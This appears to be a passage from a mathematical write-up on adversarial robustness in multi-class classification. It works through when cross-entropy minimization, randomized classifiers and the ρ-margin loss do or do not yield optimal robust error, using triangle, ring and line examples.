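Farnia and Tse (2016), in *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning*, connected robust prediction with entropy. Their principle of maximum conditional entropy says that a learner who knows only that the data distribution lies in some set should predict as if the distribution were the member of that set with the largest H(Y | X). They proved a weak version, which requires a bounded loss and so excludes cross-entropy, and a strong version, which allows cross-entropy but requires the best prediction rule to vary continuously with the distribution.

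Farnia and Tse's main sets of distributions satisfy this continuity condition for cross-entropy because they fix the distribution of the inputs. The labels may vary as long as certain averages of products of inputs and labels stay within limits. The resulting method is logistic regression with a penalty on the size of the weights. An adversary in a W∞ ball instead moves the inputs and keeps the labels fixed.

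The strong version's conclusion, that every best rule for the maximum-entropy distribution is also a best rule against the whole set, then fails. In the earlier two-input example with ε = 0.6, the adversary maximizes entropy by moving all the mass to 0.5. A rule that predicts probabilities of 1/2 there is optimal for the displaced data but can be arbitrarily bad at other points the adversary could have used.

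### Three classes at the corners of a triangle

In one example, three equally likely classes lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with side 2, and ε = 1. The balls of radius ε around any two corners touch at the midpoint of the side between them, and no point belongs to all three balls.

In the cross-entropy game, the adversary can move half of each class's mass to each of its two adjacent midpoints. Every midpoint then holds two labels in equal amounts, so H(Y | X′) = ln 2. The learner can keep the risk to at most ln 2 by assigning probability 1/2 to each of the two labels at a midpoint and probability 1 to the true label elsewhere in its ball. These choices form a saddle point, so the value of the game is ln 2 ≈ 0.693.

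If the learner draws its prediction from these probabilities, its adversarial error is 1/2, which García Trillos and colleagues showed is the value of the zero-one game. A deterministic classifier must choose one label at each midpoint, and any two classes share a midpoint, so at most one class can be safe from attack. Its error is therefore at least 2/3, and always predicting the same label achieves this bound. Pydi and Jog proved that with two classes, the zero-one game has a saddle point in which the classifier is deterministic. García Trillos and colleagues proved that the triangle has no such saddle point.

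The optimal probabilities are tied at every midpoint, so they do not determine which label a deterministic classifier should choose there. If ties go to the first label over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first, every class loses at one of its midpoints and the error is 1.

The ties also persist when the classes are unequal, as long as no class has more than half the data. With shares of 40%, 30% and 30%, the best deterministic classifier always predicts the largest class and has an error of 60%. But the optimal cross-entropy probabilities at the midpoints are still 1/2 each, so they do not show which class is largest.

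At ε = 1, the example relies on the closed balls used throughout, because open balls would not touch. García Trillos and colleagues illustrate the difference in their later paper with two points exactly 2ε apart, where the optimal error is 1/2 for closed balls and 0 for open ones. When ε is slightly larger, the overlaps have positive area and the choice between open and closed balls no longer matters.

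| Budget ε | Lowest error, random prediction | Lowest error, deterministic | Value under cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| from 1 to just below 1.155 | 1/2 | 2/3 | ln 2 |
| 1.155 or more | 2/3 | 2/3 | ln 3 |

Once ε reaches 2/√3 ≈ 1.155, the adversary can move all three classes to the centre, and randomization stops helping. The gap between randomized and deterministic classifiers can be larger with more classes. If K equally likely classes all lie at distance 2 from one another and ε = 1, the best randomized classifier still has an error of 1/2, while the best deterministic classifier has an error of 1 − 1/K, or 90% for ten classes.

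In any dataset, a low adversarial cross-entropy R limits the error of random predictions. By Jensen's inequality, that error is at most

1 − e^(−R),

which is exactly 1/2 in the triangle. If the learner predicts the most likely label instead, the earlier bound of R/ln 2 applies. The second bound is uninformative in the triangle, but both go to zero with R. Cross-entropy therefore remains consistent with any number of classes if the learner can bring the adversarial cross-entropy arbitrarily close to zero, as it can when different classes lie more than 2ε apart.

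### Where randomization helps

In 2025, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues studied randomized classifiers for discrete data with several classes. They formulated the risk minimization problems as set packing, the standard problem of selecting items with the greatest total weight so that no two conflict. Two examples conflict if they have different labels and their balls overlap. A deterministic classifier can make a set of examples safe from attack exactly when no two conflict. A randomized classifier solves a relaxed version of the problem that replaces yes-or-no choices with fractions g(z).

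Gnecco Heredia and colleagues used this connection to identify three structural conditions on the support of the data. The theory of perfect graphs provides one way to see what such conditions look like. By the strong perfect graph theorem, randomization can lower the optimal error on a finite dataset only if the data contain at least one of these patterns:

- three or more examples that all conflict with one another but whose balls share no common point, as in the triangle;
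- a ring of five or more examples, odd in number, in which each conflicts only with its two neighbours;
- a ring of seven or more examples, odd in number, in which each conflicts with all the others except its two neighbours.

None of these patterns can occur with two classes. Three examples cannot all have different labels, and the labels around a ring of conflicts must alternate, so the ring must contain an even number of examples. This recovers the earlier result that a deterministic classifier can match any randomized one in binary classification.

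The norm also matters. Under the maximum norm, the ε-balls are axis-aligned boxes. If every two boxes in a group overlap, all of them share a point, so the triangle pattern cannot occur, but a ring of conflicts still can. Suppose five equally weighted examples lie in the plane at (0, 0), (2, 0), (3, 2), (1, 3) and (−1, 2), with labels A, B, A, B and C, and ε = 1.2. Each example conflicts only with its two neighbours in the ring. A deterministic classifier can protect at most two of the five, so its error is at least 3/5, while a randomized one can achieve 1/2 by giving every true label a probability of at least 1/2 throughout its example's ball.

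### Cross-entropy can favour the wrong classifier

Li and Telgarsky showed that, with two classes, an exact minimizer of the adversarial logistic risk also minimizes the adversarial classification risk. This fails with three classes, even when there are no ties and randomization offers no advantage.

Consider the following data on a line, with ε = 0.6.

| Input | Label | Share of the data | Guaranteed probability g at the cross-entropy optimum |
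|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | B | 22% | 0.33 |
| −1 | C | 18% | 0.27 |
| 0 | A | 40% | 0.40 |
| 1 | B | 20% | 0.60 |

The input at 0 shares the interval from −0.6 to −0.4 with the examples on its left and the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 with the example on its right. If a is the guaranteed probability of label A, the other labels share the remaining 1 − a in each overlap. The learner maximizes 0.4 ln a + 0.6 ln(1 − a) plus a constant, which gives a = 0.4. At the saddle point, the adversary sends two thirds of the A examples to the left overlap and one third to the right. The label proportions in each overlap then match the learner's probabilities, and the value of the game is 0.948.

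A learner that predicts the most likely label chooses A in the left overlap, with probability 0.40 against 0.33 and 0.27, and B in the right overlap, with 0.60 against 0.40. The adversary can therefore cause an error on every A example by moving it right, and on every example at −1 by moving it into the left overlap. Only the B examples at 1 are safe, so the adversarial error is 80%. Always predicting B has an error of 58%, which is the lowest possible even with randomization.

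This happens because the probability a label needs to be the most likely one differs from place to place. With two classes, the more likely label always has a probability of at least 1/2. Here, a probability of 0.40 makes A the most likely label on the left, where B and C split the remaining 0.60, but not on the right. Predicting A on the left makes every example at −1 an error without protecting any A example.

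Every sequence that minimizes the logistic risk fails in this example, whereas only some do in the binary counterexamples. The optimal g is unique, and the guaranteed probabilities add up to 1 in each overlap, so every minimizing sequence approaches the same probabilities there and ends with an error of 80%. Drawing the label from these probabilities would give an error of about 60%, close to the optimum.

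The example also rules out a multi-class version of the theorem that one attack is optimal for every loss, because no attack here maximizes both the conditional entropy and the zero-one loss. Under the cross-entropy attack, the best classifier errs on 53% of the data. The adversary can raise this to 58% by dividing the A examples equally between the two overlaps, but this lowers the conditional entropy from 0.948 to about 0.934.

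For convex losses with two classes and data that have a density, a unique optimal classifier guarantees consistency, but this guarantee fails with more than two classes. In this example, the optimal deterministic classifier is essentially unique, since all such classifiers predict B throughout the outer balls and differ only where their predictions don't affect the error. The conclusion still holds if each input is spread over a very short interval, which gives the data a density.

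### A consistent loss without strong duality

The ρ-margin loss remains consistent with any number of classes. Let the margin be the true label's score minus the highest score of any other label, and write R^ε_ρ for the adversarial ρ-margin risk. As with two classes, R^ε(f) ≤ R^ε_ρ(f). For any deterministic classifier, a score of ρ for the predicted label and 0 for the others makes the two risks equal. Their lowest values are therefore the same, and

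R^ε(f) − inf R^ε ≤ R^ε_ρ(f) − inf R^ε_ρ

for every f. This is Frank and Niles-Weed's binary bound, but the proof no longer needs a minimax theorem. On the line above, a learner who nearly minimized this loss would have an error close to 58%.

Strong duality holds for the two-class surrogate game whether or not the loss is convex, but with three classes it can fail for the non-convex ρ-margin loss. In the triangle, the learner's lowest adversarial ρ-margin risk is 2/3, the same as the lowest error of a deterministic classifier. If the adversary moves first, the risk is at most 1/2, because the learner can predict the most likely label at each displaced point with a margin of ρ. For cross-entropy, convexity preserves strong duality, but the optimal probabilities can still lead to the wrong deterministic classifier.

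*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) reviews exact results on adversarial consistency, but none for more than two classes. The two characterizations it cites, Frank and Niles-Weed's condition for all distributions and Frank's for a fixed distribution, concern binary classification, as do Frank's bounds on the rate of convergence. A multi-class condition would have to specify how the learner turns its scores into a label, because the same cross-entropy optimum gives an error of 80% or about 60% on the line depending on that choice.
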